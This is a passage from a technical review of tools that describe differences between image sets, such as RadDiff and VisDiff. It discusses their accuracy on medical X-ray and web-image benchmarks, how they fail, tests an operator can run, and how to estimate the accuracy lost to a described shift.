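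Refinement can also preserve a mistake, because each round starts from the candidates that did well in the previous one. In another pair, set A showed dense consolidation in the upper lobe of the right lung. The first-round candidates described opacities in both lungs, and so did the refined ones. The researchers call the refined statements more anatomically specific, but none of the examples they list mentions the right upper lobe.

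Visual search adds a step to refinement in which the language model returns, for each leading candidate, the corners of a rectangle where the difference should be visible. The system crops that region from images in both sets, and the next round uses the enlarged crops. The results provide little evidence that visual search helps. The full system scored one point more than refinement with ten candidates and two more than refinement with five, but on the hard pairs, the best of its top five descriptions scored 31% on average, compared with 54% for refinement with five candidates.

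The final score of 47% is also uncertain, since with only 57 pairs its 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 60%. The team chose the number of refinement rounds after comparing results on these same pairs, so the system may do somewhat worse on new ones. The 15.5-point gain from the medical captions and verifier is large enough that neither problem puts it in doubt.

### Hard pairs and expert reports

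On the hard pairs, the full system scored three out of 13 points. One of these pairs contrasts X-rays that show a lung nodule with X-rays that don't. According to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*, researchers at Kobe University tested six vision-language models on 247 images, and the models detected from less than 1% to 27% of nodules. If a captioning model misses most nodules, its captions give the proposer little basis for suggesting nodules as a difference.

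To measure the benefit of better captions, the Stanford team replaced CheXagent's text with the radiologists' reports. With refinement but without visual search, Acc@1 was 50.88%, only two more correct pairs out of 57 than the full system. The team concluded that generated reports were already good enough for this task. That may be true on average, but on the hard pairs, expert reports raised Acc@1 from 23% to 42% and Acc@5 from 31% to 65%. GPT-4o-mini also used these expert reports to sort the images, so the test is close to a best case for captions.

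Ranking remained a problem even with expert reports. Before refinement, the lists contained candidates worth 55.5 of the 57 points, but the top-ranked candidates earned only 21.5. A better verifier could therefore help more than better captions, which alone would leave many correct descriptions too far down the list for an operator to notice.

The matches can be loose. In one easy pair, the feeding tube had gone into an airway in set A and the stomach in set B. The paper's example of RadDiff's output for this pair is that breathing tubes were more often above the point where the windpipe divides. Staff who read that description would not learn that feeding tubes were in patients' airways, which can be dangerous.

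### Three comparisons of patients

The team also applied RadDiff to three questions without known answers. Radiologists considered the findings meaningful and clinically consistent. But *RadDiff* doesn't report how often each finding occurred in the two sets, so readers can't judge the size of the differences.

The first comparison was between pneumonia patients who died in hospital and those who survived or died at least a year later. The team identified pneumonia from diagnosis codes and drew equal numbers of patients from each sex and age group. X-rays of patients who died in hospital had more tubes and catheters, more widespread opacities in both lungs and more fluid around the lungs. The researchers plausibly interpret the devices as a sign of intensive treatment and severe illness. They also describe RadDiff's findings as imaging biomarkers for early risk assessment, but the experiment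 didn't test whether they predict death in new patients, and a breathing tube may mainly show that doctors already considered the patient very ill.

Another comparison, between deaths within 90 days and deaths in hospital, shows why an operator shouldn't treat every candidate as a finding. The list for the 90-day group includes both "Widespread bilateral parenchymal opacities more frequent" and the absence of such opacities, so some of the candidates must have little or no support in the data.

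The second comparison was between COVID-19 patients over 60 and patients aged 40 or under, with the sexes balanced. RadDiff associated older patients with overinflated lungs and signs of emphysema, and younger ones with diffuse opacities and normal heart outlines. The researchers interpret this as chronic lung damage in the older group and acute infection in the younger one. They ran the comparison in both directions and report consistent results. Running both directions is also a useful check for a drift monitor, but it can't separate the effects of age from those of smoking or illness severity.

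### Images classed as White or Asian

For the third comparison, the team trained a classifier to predict patients' race from 15,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients. Its accuracy was about 75%. To find out what the classifier might be using, the team then used RadDiff to compare X-rays classified as White with X-rays classified as Asian, including only those classified with more than 95% probability.

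RadDiff associated the White set with large hiatal hernias and with particular positions of breathing tubes and Port-A-Caths (devices under the skin for giving drugs into a vein). Seven of the top ten differences for the Asian set emphasised normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs, compared with none of the top ten for the White set.

The researchers suggest that the device positions reflect differences in practice between institutions, but they did not compare institutions. The other two applications used MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single hospital, and if this application did too, the explanation can't be right. The researchers also connect the normal findings with underdiagnosis, where a model misses disease in some groups more than in others. Testing this would have required running a diagnostic model and comparing its errors across groups. RadDiff's results could also arise if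 the White patients were older, since hiatal hernias and overinflated lungs become more common with age. The researchers did not balance the classifier's training data, and the paper describes no matching by age for this comparison.

Other studies make it unlikely that these findings are the classifier's main cue. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, models that received only the diagnoses predicted race much less accurately than models that received the X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes the cues as spread across the whole image. It cites earlier work that predicted race from the distribution of grey levels alone, without any information about anatomy. It also cites work that found that the view, such as whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, contributed a lot.

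None of the team's published statements for this comparison mentions brightness, contrast or view. The classifier may not have used these cues, or RadDiff may have missed them. To find out, the researchers could have adjusted the brightness of the X-rays or covered the devices in them, then checked whether the classifier's predictions changed.

### New scanners and other acquisition changes

An acquisition shift occurs when different machines, settings or image processing change how images look without a corresponding change in the patients. RadDiffBench contains almost no examples of this. One easy pair contrasts single-view examinations with examinations that include a side view, and one medium pair includes X-rays whose reports note low sensitivity because the patient was lying down. The paper reports scores by difficulty rather than for each pair, so it is unclear whether RadDiff described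 these differences correctly.

The benchmark also differs from deployment in other ways. It compares groups of patients from one archive rather than images from before and after a change. Each finding should also be present in every image in one set and absent from the other set, whereas a new scanner may supply only a small share of a hospital's images.

RadDiff's design makes it less likely to describe acquisition changes. The task definition specifies anatomical and pathological differences, and the prompt for visual search includes the instruction "Eliminate false positives or artifacts". An operator can rewrite the prompts, but retraining the medical models is harder. CheXzero learned from radiologists' reports, which describe findings in detail but probably contain little about the noise or sharpness of images from a particular machine, so it may not reliably match images to a phrase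 such as "stronger edge enhancement".

Some newer models are trained to rely less on how an X-ray was acquired. *Meta-CLIP* (2026) trains a CLIP-style model to match X-rays with their reports, and gives more weight to comparisons between X-rays from similar machines and settings. Scanner differences are then of little use for picking the right report, so the model has to use other evidence. This should help it recognise disease across hospitals, but could make it worse at verifying descriptions of a scanner change. An operator may need one verifier for clinical findings and another for image quality.

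Embeddings can still contain information about the source of an image. As described earlier, Roschewitz and colleagues detected most scanner shifts in mammograms by comparing embeddings. Bouaziz and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use an X-ray's embedding to predict which folder of a dataset it came from, although the folders may not correspond to hospitals or machines. Neither result shows that a model can describe the difference in words.

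*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) describes differences between groups of tissue slides. Its method, SCOPE, starts with a classifier that separates the groups. SCOPE then uses SpLiCE to express each slide's embedding as a mixture of about 25 concepts from a list of 989, and finds which concepts contribute most to the classifier's output. A language model turns these concepts into a description.

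On seven tasks with known answers, SCOPE's descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.50. F1 combines the share of statements that are correct with the share of the reference description that they recover. A related method that scored every concept by cosine similarity reached 0.11, about the same as picking concepts at random (0.09). The embedding model mattered here too. With two other models, SCOPE scored 0.27 and 0.22, although classifiers built on all three models did well. A model's classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it describes differences. SCOPE is unlikely to report a new scanner or stain, because the researchers removed terms that don't describe tissue structure from its list of concepts.

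The closest example of a description tool finding a change in how images were made comes from dermatology. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*, trained a CLIP-style model called MONET on 105,550 skin images with text from the medical literature. They used it to score concepts in more than 70,000 skin images. According to the University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), lesions photographed next to orange stickers were mostly benign. Kim suggests that dermatologists often used the stickers on children, who tend to have benign lesions. If a hospital stopped using the stickers, a classifier that relied on them could get worse. But a sticker is a visible object with a common name, which makes it much easier to describe than a slight change in contrast.

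For many changes in image acquisition, an operator should start with the DICOM header usually included in medical image files. The header can record the machine's manufacturer, model and exposure settings. A count might show that a new machine now supplies 40% of the images. However, this information is often incomplete or inconsistent in large archives, according to *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026). A description tool could help by showing what the machine changed in the images, or by revealing a change that the header doesn't record.

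Existing data would allow a direct test. Roschewitz and colleagues used chest X-rays from two scanners (PadChest) and mammograms from six (EMBED). Researchers could match images from two scanners by diagnosis, age and sex, and ask people who know the scanners to list the visible differences in advance. They could then run RadDiff with a prompt about image quality and compare its descriptions with that list. If the top description named a disease instead, either the matching was incomplete or the verifier had misclassified a difference in image quality as a difference in health.

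## How accurate the descriptions are and how they fail

Two real collections of images usually differ in many ways, so it can be hard to tell whether a tool's unexpected description is wrong or describes a real difference nobody had noticed. To measure accuracy, researchers build two sets that differ in one known way and count how often a tool finds that difference. Dunlap and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind for images, VisDiffBench. The VisDiff scores in earlier sections come from its 187 pairs of sets.

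For each of 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "men wearing Rolex watches" and "men wearing Omega watches". The researchers searched the web for each sentence and kept the first 100 images. The first sentence served as the correct answer, or label. These 150 pairs are divided equally into easy, medium and hard. In the other 37 pairs, the two sets of images differ in style or setting.

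A right answer can take many forms, so GPT-4 also does the grading. It gives half a point to a description that is broader or narrower than the label, such as "animals in the snow" when the label is "dogs in the snow". On 200 answers, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the average scores of four people, compared with 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of words. GPT-4 still makes mistakes, such as giving "green apples" half a point when the label was "green apples in a basket" and the other set showed red ones.

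A high correlation shows that GPT-4 and people rank answers similarly, but a grader that always scored too high by the same amount would have the same correlation. Truetsch and colleagues checked agreement more directly with gpt-oss-120b, an open language model. It gave the same score as a person on 80.3% of more than 1,000 VisDiffBench answers, with an average error of 0.104 points. These figures imply that nearly all disagreements were about half a point and that the model was off by a full point on only about 1% of answers.

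*VDiff-Bench* needs no grader because the model chooses the real difference between two images from a list. This makes scoring exact, but recognising the right answer is easier than generating it, and an operator responding to a shift alarm has no list to choose from.

### Scores on planted differences

The table shows how often the top description was right (Acc@1, with half credit for partial matches).

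| System | Test pairs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff (2023) | VisDiffBench | 88% | 75% | 61% |
| VisDiff with *ImageSet2Text*'s descriptions (2025) | VisDiffBench | 90% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL proposer, SigLIP 2 verifier (2026) | Traffic photographs | 84% | 75% | 59% |

The third row comes from Truetsch and colleagues, who collected 180 pairs of traffic image sets from the web using much the same method as VisDiffBench. They used VisDiffBench only to check their grader. Their scores are close to those from 2023, although their models are much newer. The newer models may still have helped, because both sets in a traffic pair always show the same kind of object, and even the easy pairs may be harder than telling dogs from cats.

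They also built 60 pairs from the labelled images of self-driving cars, which are closer to what a monitor would receive. Acc@1 was 56% when the proposer was given the images and 60% when it was given captions. Many of these images were small, dark or blurred, and some of the differences are hard even for people to identify, such as the difference between a parked car and a stopped car with a driver inside.

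For a human baseline, Dunlap and colleagues had three people write down the differences between the image sets in each VisDiffBench pair, usually one or two and at most five. The annotators then saw the label and judged that it matched something they had written 76% of the time. Averaged over all 187 pairs, VisDiff's Acc@1 is about 75% and its Acc@5 about 90%. VisDiff is therefore roughly as good at this test as a person who doesn't know the answer, although the annotators graded their own matches and could not give half points. They also judged the label to be the best description only 93% of the time, so a tool sometimes loses points for giving a better one.

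### Mixed sets and rare differences

In VisDiffBench, the planted feature is present in almost every image in one set and almost none in the other. Dunlap and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they swapped some images between the two sets. They call the result's cleanness its purity. At 40% purity, they have swapped 30% of the images, so a feature that was in all of one set and none of the other is now in 70% and 30%. The true score s(y) is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same number as the purity. On the hard pairs, VisDiff's Acc@1 fell only from 63% to 49%. (The 63% comes from a test with three runs, which probably explains why it differs from the 61% in the table.)

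This is a good result for changes that affect many images. At 40% purity, random samples of 20 images from each set still contain about 14 with the feature in one sample and six in the other, so the proposer sees many examples of the difference. When a change is rare, it sees few.

Truetsch and colleagues tested rare changes by adding images from a third set to both of the sets being compared. Accuracy held up until the added images made up about half of each set, then dropped quickly, and no method was reliable when the planted feature was very rare. They point out that only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles in one driving dataset are ambulances. If a proposer is given three random samples of 20 vehicles, the chance that they include even one ambulance is about 0.3%. A verifier can detect a weak difference by averaging over the whole dataset, but only if the proposer has suggested that difference.

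### When nothing has changed

At 0% purity, Dunlap and colleagues had swapped half of the images between the two sets, making them statistically the same. VisDiff's accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they say is expected because VisDiff filters out invalid differences. But near-zero accuracy doesn't show that VisDiff returned nothing, because the grader compares each answer with the original label, and five false descriptions score zero just as an empty list does. The paper doesn't report how many runs had at least one description that passed the filter, which is the number needed to tell these cases apart.

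There are reasons to expect false descriptions. VisDiff's prompt asks GPT-4 for ten differences in each round and gives it no way to answer that there are none. The filter, as explained earlier, lets through 5% of the candidates that describe no real difference. Swapping exactly half of the images also balances the planted feature perfectly, but other features can still differ by chance.

None of the three papers behind the table reports how often its system returns a description when nothing has changed. The nearest figure comes from Truetsch and colleagues, whose single-pass method still returned the original difference for 35% of fully shuffled pairs. The rate of false descriptions on these pairs was at least 35%, since any other description would also have been false.

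The missing number, how often the tool returns nothing for a false alarm, matters a lot to an operator. Suppose half of 100 alarms are false, and the tool's top description is right for 60% of the real changes. If the tool always returns a description, the operator reads 100, of which 30 are right. If it returns nothing for nine out of ten false alarms, the operator reads only 55, including the same 30.

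A loose definition of success can hide failures. Jiang and colleagues count a difference between two collections of text as valid if a language model finds the property over one percentage point more often in one than in the other. If each collection has 1,000 unrelated documents, drawn from sources where 20% of documents have the property, the measured difference will still exceed one point in the predicted direction about 29% of the time.

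Researchers have measured false reports more directly for pairs of single images. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 vision-language models to list the differences between two screenshots of a web page. The screenshots were identical in 500 of the pairs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 reported a difference in 0.4% of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.6%, and the worst model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, in 24.2%. Two models never reported a false difference, but they found only 4% and 5% of the real ones.

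Those low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they probably don't carry over to comparisons of sets. Identical screenshots have no differences, while two random samples of X-rays always differ in some way, so the model has to distinguish meaningful differences from those due to chance.

### Descriptions that are too narrow or depend on wording

In one VisDiffBench pair, the first set showed birds in flight and the second showed aeroplanes. VisDiff ranked "images of seagulls in flight" above "birds in flight". If a wildlife charity got this description of a change in its camera images, it might look for a cause on the coast even though birds of every kind had become more common.

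The description "seagulls" can separate a set of birds from a set of aeroplanes very well even if it is false for most of the birds. This may be because almost any bird looks more like a seagull than an aeroplane does. Dunlap and colleagues blame outliers, meaning a few images with unusual similarity scores. That is less likely, because AUROC, the measure of separation, depends only on the order of the scores, and a few extreme values can't change it much. The operator can catch the error by asking a vision-language model whether each description is true of each image in a sample. If 25% of the first set shows seagulls and 98% shows birds, "birds" is the better description.

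Small changes in wording can also change CLIP's scores a lot, so a candidate's rank depends partly on how the language model phrased it. *ImageSet2Text* describes the opposite problem, in which CLIP can't distinguish "tea" from "tea-like". One could have a language model rephrase each leading candidate five times and compare the AUROCs of the different versions. If a candidate's AUROCs range from 0.55 to 0.75, its original score and rank don't mean much.

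VisDiff also struggles with position. It often gives a low rank to descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch" because CLIP represents location poorly. VisDiffBench doesn't measure how much this matters because it has no pairs that differ in position. This is partly because web searches handle position poorly too. For example, a search for "a cat to the left of a dog" often returns images with the cat on the right. The benchmark also has no pairs that differ in size or image quality, so its scores don't measure how well VisDiff would describe changes in images caused by a new camera.

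### Small differences between images

Two benchmarks from 2026 give some idea of how well newer models detect the kinds of difference that VisDiffBench leaves out. Both use pairs of single images, mostly with multiple-choice questions. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) has about 13,000 questions on ten kinds of difference. The best model, GPT-5-thinking, answered 77.8% correctly, compared with 95.5% for people and 43.3% for random guessing. It did worse on changes in position (59.9%, compared with 95% for people) and in camera viewpoint (68.5%, compared with 98%).

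On image quality, GPT-5-thinking scored 84.8%, where guessing would score 50%. This is limited evidence that it could detect a new scanner, because the test is fairly easy. Annotators chose the best and worst of ten frames from a video, so the blur, noise or compression was obvious to them. In a separate test with artificial images, GPT-4o did little better than guessing when one object's brightness changed by 5%, and it scored above 70% only when the change reached about 25%. When models had to describe a difference in their own words, a language model graded only 43% of the best model's answers as correct.

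*DiCoBench* (Li and Peng, 2026) uses sharper images in which the relevant area takes up less than 5% of the picture. On questions about both differences and similarities, Gemini-3-Pro got 58.1% right and people got 98.3%. The model did well when an object had been replaced or removed (89.5%), but much worse when only the object's colour, material or shape had changed (49.4%). The most common error was missing the relevant detail, though Gemini-3-Pro also reported differences between identical images. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter, which may have lowered their scores. People also did much worse when they had only 30 seconds.

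All the models in these tests have successors, which may do better. Training on small differences also helps. Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination at a Glance*, blame the problem partly on a shortage of training images that differ in only one small way. They made more than 50,000 examples with an image editor, and a model trained on them detected small edits better. When Kim and colleagues trained a small open model on some of their own questions, its score on image quality rose from 70.9% to 85.9%. A hospital could similarly train a model on altered copies of its old X-rays.

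A verifier can be useful on large sets even if it is unreliable on single pairs. If it picks the noisier of two images correctly only 55% of the time, that accuracy over 1,000 independent pairs is more than three standard errors above chance. The harder step is getting a proposer to suggest "noisy images" when it can barely detect the noise.

### Changes with no short description

Some shifts are easy to measure but hard to put into words. A software update might compress images slightly more, or a new sensor might add noise in dark areas. Words such as "grainy" or "blurred" describe these effects only roughly, and embeddings may barely change. In *DiffSpot*, the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of two screenshots had almost no relation to how often models found the change between them (a correlation of 0.06). The amount of pixel change didn't predict it either. Models were good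 at noticing when a row of text had moved, but the best model found only 27% of the changes to a colour gradient.

For changes like these, a few lines of code that measure noise, sharpness or compression will usually work better than a description. Code can also measure how large a described change is. When Dunlap and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, "vibrant colors" was among the top descriptions, but average colour saturation was only 2% higher in the newer version's images, and about 5% higher with a second collection of prompts. Someone who read only the description would probably imagine a bigger difference.

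A shift can also consist of many small changes. Suppose 100 unrelated properties each rise from 50% to 55% of images. A classifier that combines all of them can separate the two sets with an AUROC of about 0.76, which is enough to set off most alarms. But each property alone has an AUROC of only 0.525. With 500 images in each set, only about a third of the properties would pass a test at p < 0.05, and hardly any would pass after a correction for 100 tests. The tool would report one or two of the changes, or none, and the operator might conclude that the shift was minor.

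To check whether the descriptions miss part of the shift, the operator can train a classifier on half of the images to tell the two sets apart and measure its AUROC on the other half. The operator can then train a second classifier using only the verifier's scores for the reported descriptions. If the first reaches an AUROC of 0.76 and the second 0.55, the descriptions leave out most of what changed. The report should then include that gap so that readers don't assume the list is complete.

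### True descriptions of something else

A description can also be true but name only a correlate of the underlying change. When VisDiff compared the two versions of ImageNet, its top description for the whole dataset concerned Instagram. Its descriptions for single classes included "apps like Twitter and Whatsapp" for the hand-held computer class and "men's gymnastics events" for the horizontal bar class, where some photographs came from the 2012 Olympics. The date of the photographs could explain all of these descriptions, and upload records confirm that the images in the second version are more recent than those in the first.

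Removing Instagram-style photographs to fix the problem would leave the gymnasts and the phone apps in place. Several descriptions with one cause can also be mistaken for separate findings. When Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, five of the top eight descriptions were about construction work.

If records are available, the operator can often tell a change that merely accompanies the shift from the shift itself. Suppose the share of a hospital's X-ray images taken on portable machines rises from 20% to 50%. Both before and after, patients are lying down in 90% of portable images and 10% of the others. The share of images that fit the description "the patient is lying down" therefore rises from 26% to 50%, and a tool may well report this first, because posture is easier to see than the type of machine. But if the operator compares images from the same type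 of machine, the rate stays at 90% for portable machines and 10% for the others, so the change in machines accounts for the change in posture.

In the reverse comparison, by contrast, the share of portable images among patients who are lying down rises from 69% to 90%. This suggests that the underlying change was in the machine rather than in posture, although it doesn't explain why staff are using portable machines more. The method also depends on having a record of the machine. If the real change is in something nobody recorded, the operator may see only the recorded attributes that changed along with it.

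### Tests an operator can run

Published scores come from other people's images, so a team should also test a tool on its own images. The first test is to run the whole system on two random halves of the reference set, as suggested earlier. If 20 runs produce no false descriptions, the team can conclude only that the false-description rate is probably below 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 runs with no false descriptions.

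The same runs also provide a threshold for real comparisons. The team records the top score in each of 20 runs in which nothing changed, using sets of the same size as the real ones. If nothing had changed in the real comparison either, its top score would beat all 20 only about one time in 21. This threshold accounts for the number of candidates the system tries, because every run goes through the same search.

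Comparing months that the team has already accepted as normal is also useful, because two ordinary months differ more than random halves of one period. The descriptions may well be true, such as more pneumonia in January, and they give the team an idea of what the tool reports when there is no need to act. Another useful test is to mix the reference and deployment images and split the mixture at random. If the tool returns the same description as in the real comparison, it is describing variety among the images rather than a difference between the sets, as Truetsch and colleagues' single-pass method seems to have done.

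These tests measure false descriptions. To measure missed changes, the team can plant one by recompressing the images in one half, adding noise to them, or replacing some with images from a portable machine. Someone should write down in advance which descriptions will count as right, because almost any answer can seem close afterwards. The team should also vary the share of images it changes, for example 50%, 20% and 5%, since a tool may find a change at 50% but miss it at 5%. Even ten successes in ten tries are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. Planted changes tend to be cleaner than real ones, so a past scanner replacement the team already understands is a better test if the old images are still available.

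Finally, the team can repeat the real comparison with new random seeds, so that the proposer gets different images each time. A description that appears in nine of ten runs is less likely to be the result of one unusual sample. One that appears in two runs may still be true, because a rare feature won't be in every sample. The team also needs to look at the images, because a verifier that labels low contrast as blur could make the same error in all ten runs.

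*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares the answers of two language models, typically using 20 pairs of answers to propose a difference and separate answers to test it. It then checks whether the difference also appears on other groups of prompts. This last check would also suit monitoring, where a hospital could apply it across sites. If "tubes are visible" has become more common at only one site, the operator knows to start investigating there.

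## Working out whether a described shift is harmful

Suppose a hospital has confirmed that far more of its X-rays now come from portable machines. It still doesn't know whether its model makes more mistakes. That depends on how accurate the model is on portable X-rays and on the others, and whether either figure has changed.

### Share and accuracy

Any yes-or-no description divides the data into a slice where it holds and the rest. Let p be the slice's share of the data, a the model's accuracy inside the slice and b its accuracy outside. Overall accuracy is then p · a + (1 − p) · b. Subtracting the reference figure from the deployment figure and regrouping gives

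change in accuracy = (p_dep − p_ref) · (a_ref − b_ref) + p_dep · (a_dep − a_ref) + (1 − p_dep) · (b_dep − b_ref).

The first term is the effect of the slice growing or shrinking while the model's accuracy inside and outside it stays the same. The other two are the effects of accuracy changing inside the slice and outside it. A perfect verifier measures the two shares, which determine s(y), but it doesn't measure any of the accuracies.

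Shifts with the same description and score can affect accuracy differently. Suppose a slice grows from 20% to 50% of cases, giving its description a score of 0.3, and the model is right 80% of the time inside the slice and 90% outside. Overall accuracy falls from 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88% to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85%, because more of the cases are now the kind the model finds harder. If accuracy inside the slice also drops to 70%, overall accuracy falls by another 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, to 80%. If the model had instead been 95% accurate inside the slice both before and after, the same growth would have raised overall accuracy from 91% to 92.5%.

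The first term often needs no new labels because the reference set usually has them. The team can run the verifier on that set and calculate the old accuracy inside and outside the slice. This fails only if the reference set contains few or no examples from the slice.

The same formula works for any rate, including those that can be measured without labels. In the older data from the London mammography study, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. If every woman at a site had moved from the older machine to the newer one, the first term would predict a rise of 4.6 percentage points, to 10.9%. That is close to the 11.3% and 12.3% that the researchers saw, although they did not report that any site had switched completely. Labels are still needed to tell whether the extra recalls were mistakes.

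A slice's share of the data also limits how much it can lower overall accuracy. Suppose portable X-rays rise from 2% to 11% of the stream, and the model used to be 90% accurate on every kind of X-ray. Even if it now got every portable X-ray wrong, overall accuracy would fall only to 0.89 × 90%, or about 80%. If overall accuracy has fallen to 75%, accuracy on other X-rays must have fallen too.

### How many labels it takes

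To find out whether accuracy inside the slice has changed, someone has to label new images. If the team labels n random images from the slice, and the model gets a fraction a of them right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(a · (1 − a) / n).

The table shows this margin for an accuracy of 80%. The last column gives the drop from 80% that a test at p < 0.05 would detect four times out of five, assuming the team knows the old accuracy precisely.

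| Labels from the slice | Margin of error (points) | Detectable fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 22 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 |
| 250 | 5 | 7 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Thirty labels are therefore enough to discover that a model no longer works on portable X-rays, and a few hundred give a usable estimate of a moderate drop in performance.

The description reduces the labelling needed because the verifier can use it to find the relevant images. If portable X-rays make up 11% of the stream, a random sample would need about 900 images to include 100 of them. If they make up half the stream, it would need only about 200. An operator with no description could measure overall accuracy, but detecting a fall from 88% to 85% would take nearly 1,000 labels and wouldn't show where the extra errors were.

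The team should also label some images from outside the slice. If accuracy has fallen there as well, the description has missed part of the problem. Labellers can also record whether the description is true of each image, because the verifier's mistakes hide part of the difference in accuracy. If only 70% of the images it selects belong to the slice, and the model is 70% accurate on those and 90% on the rest, the measured accuracy will be 76% instead of 70%.

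### ImageNet's lost accuracy

ImageNetV2, the second version of ImageNet's test set, is the best-studied case of a described shift with a known loss of accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) to test whether years of reuse had led models to overfit the original test set. Accuracy dropped by 11% to 14% on the new images. They concluded that reuse was unlikely to be the cause and that the new images were slightly "harder".

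After VisDiff described the new images as "photos taken from Instagram", Dunlap and colleagues checked the upload records on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the images. People had uploaded 72% of the new images in 2012–13 and 28% in 2013–14. ImageNet's creators had collected all of their images by 2010 according to the paper's appendix, or before 2012 according to its main text.

These records can't show that the later date explains the drop. If every new image and no old one dates from 2012 or later, the slice "uploaded since 2012" is identical to the new test set. Its share goes from 0 to 1, and the model has no earlier accuracy on it for comparison. A comparison within the new set would be more informative. If later photographs are harder, models should do worse on the 2013–14 uploads than on the 2012–13 uploads from the same classes.

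The paper doesn't give the share of Instagram-style photographs in each set or the models' accuracy on them, so their effect can't be calculated from it. In a related test, Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff on the original ImageNet images, comparing those that two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, both got wrong with those they got right. One of the top two descriptions of the errors was "people interacting with objects". They then used an object detector to find images with people and, in classes where about half the images had people, compared accuracy on images with and without them.

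| Model | With people | Without people | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.24% | 69.96% | 2.72 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.75% | 72.30% | 3.55 |
| Both combined | 74.86% | 77.32% | 2.46 |

The paper's text describes the decline as 3% to 4%, which is somewhat more than its own table shows.

These gaps are too small to explain much of the lost accuracy. If the share of images with people were 20 percentage points higher in the new set, the first term of the formula would give a drop of 0.5 to 0.7 points. Even if people were in every new image and no old one, the drop would be at most 3.6 points. To lose 12 points from a 20-point rise in share, a model would have to be 60 points less accurate on images with people than on images without them. This calculation leaves out the possibility that photographs with people became harder between the two sets. Instagram-style photographs might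 also have filters or unusual framing. Nobody has measured these effects.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, had already found a much larger cause. To make the new test set as difficult as the old one, Recht and colleagues had matched the two on selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that an image shows what its label says. They estimated it from about ten annotators per image, so an estimate could be too high by chance. A confusing photograph that 60% of people would accept still gets at least eight votes out of ten about 17% of the time. The Flickr candidates probably included many more confusing photographs than ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered theirs. Among images with the same measured frequency, the new ones were therefore more likely to have a true frequency below it.

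Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple model in which selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. With n annotators per image, the matched set is a mixture in which

share with ImageNet's quality = n / (n + α + β),

and the rest has the quality of the unfiltered pool. Here α and β describe the pool. With both equal to 2, as in the paper's illustration, and ten annotators, the share is 10/14, so 29% of the matched set is no better than unfiltered photographs.

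They then collected new judgements from 40 annotators per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the original measurements it was two points higher for the new images. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Dunlap and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a statistical difference between the sets, but still write that the reasons for the drop "have remained unclear".

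The effect of Instagram-style photographs could be somewhat larger than the remaining 3.6 points. If people also find these photographs harder to recognise, the correction has already removed some of their effect. Comparing Instagram-style and other images with the same selection frequency would separate the effect of style from that of selection frequency. Still, most of the drop seems to come from the matching procedure, which VisDiff could hardly have described, because selection frequency depends on an image's label and on how people judge it, and VisDiff's proposer was given only captions.

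### Dividing a drop among several changes

When two things change at once, how much of the drop in accuracy we attribute to each depends on which change we calculate first. In the earlier example, overall accuracy fell by eight points, and we attributed three to the slice's growth and five to the lower accuracy inside it. If we change the accuracy first, while the slice is still at its old share of 20%, the fall from 80% to 70% inside it lowers overall accuracy by two points. The slice's growth then lowers it by six, because the model is now 20 points less accurate inside the slice than outside.

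The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, resolves this by averaging each change's contribution over every possible order. Here it assigns 4.5 points to the growth and 3.5 to the lower accuracy. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use it in *Why did the Model Fail?* to divide a change in performance among named distribution shifts. For each combination of shifts, they estimate how the model would perform if only those shifts had happened.

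They do this by reweighting labelled reference examples. To simulate a slice growing from 20% to 50%, each example inside it gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each one outside gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted accuracy is 85%, as before. For more complicated shifts, the weights come from classifiers trained to tell the two environments apart. The method can't simulate a kind of image that the reference set lacks, because there are no such examples to reweight.

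The method also requires a causal graph, which records which variables influence which others, and measurements of every variable in it. Zhang and colleagues show why with a simple linear model. In one version, the label influences the input and the label's average shifts. In the other, the input influences the label and the input's average shifts. The model's error changes by the same amount in both, so the change in error isn't enough to tell which shift caused it, and someone who knows the field has to specify which variable influences the other.

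Verified descriptions could serve as variables in such a graph. A hospital could include "the patient is lying down" and "the image comes from a portable machine", but would have to decide which one influences the other. This is the problem of correlated attributes from the previous section, and the Shapley value doesn't remove it.

### Tests that start from the model's errors

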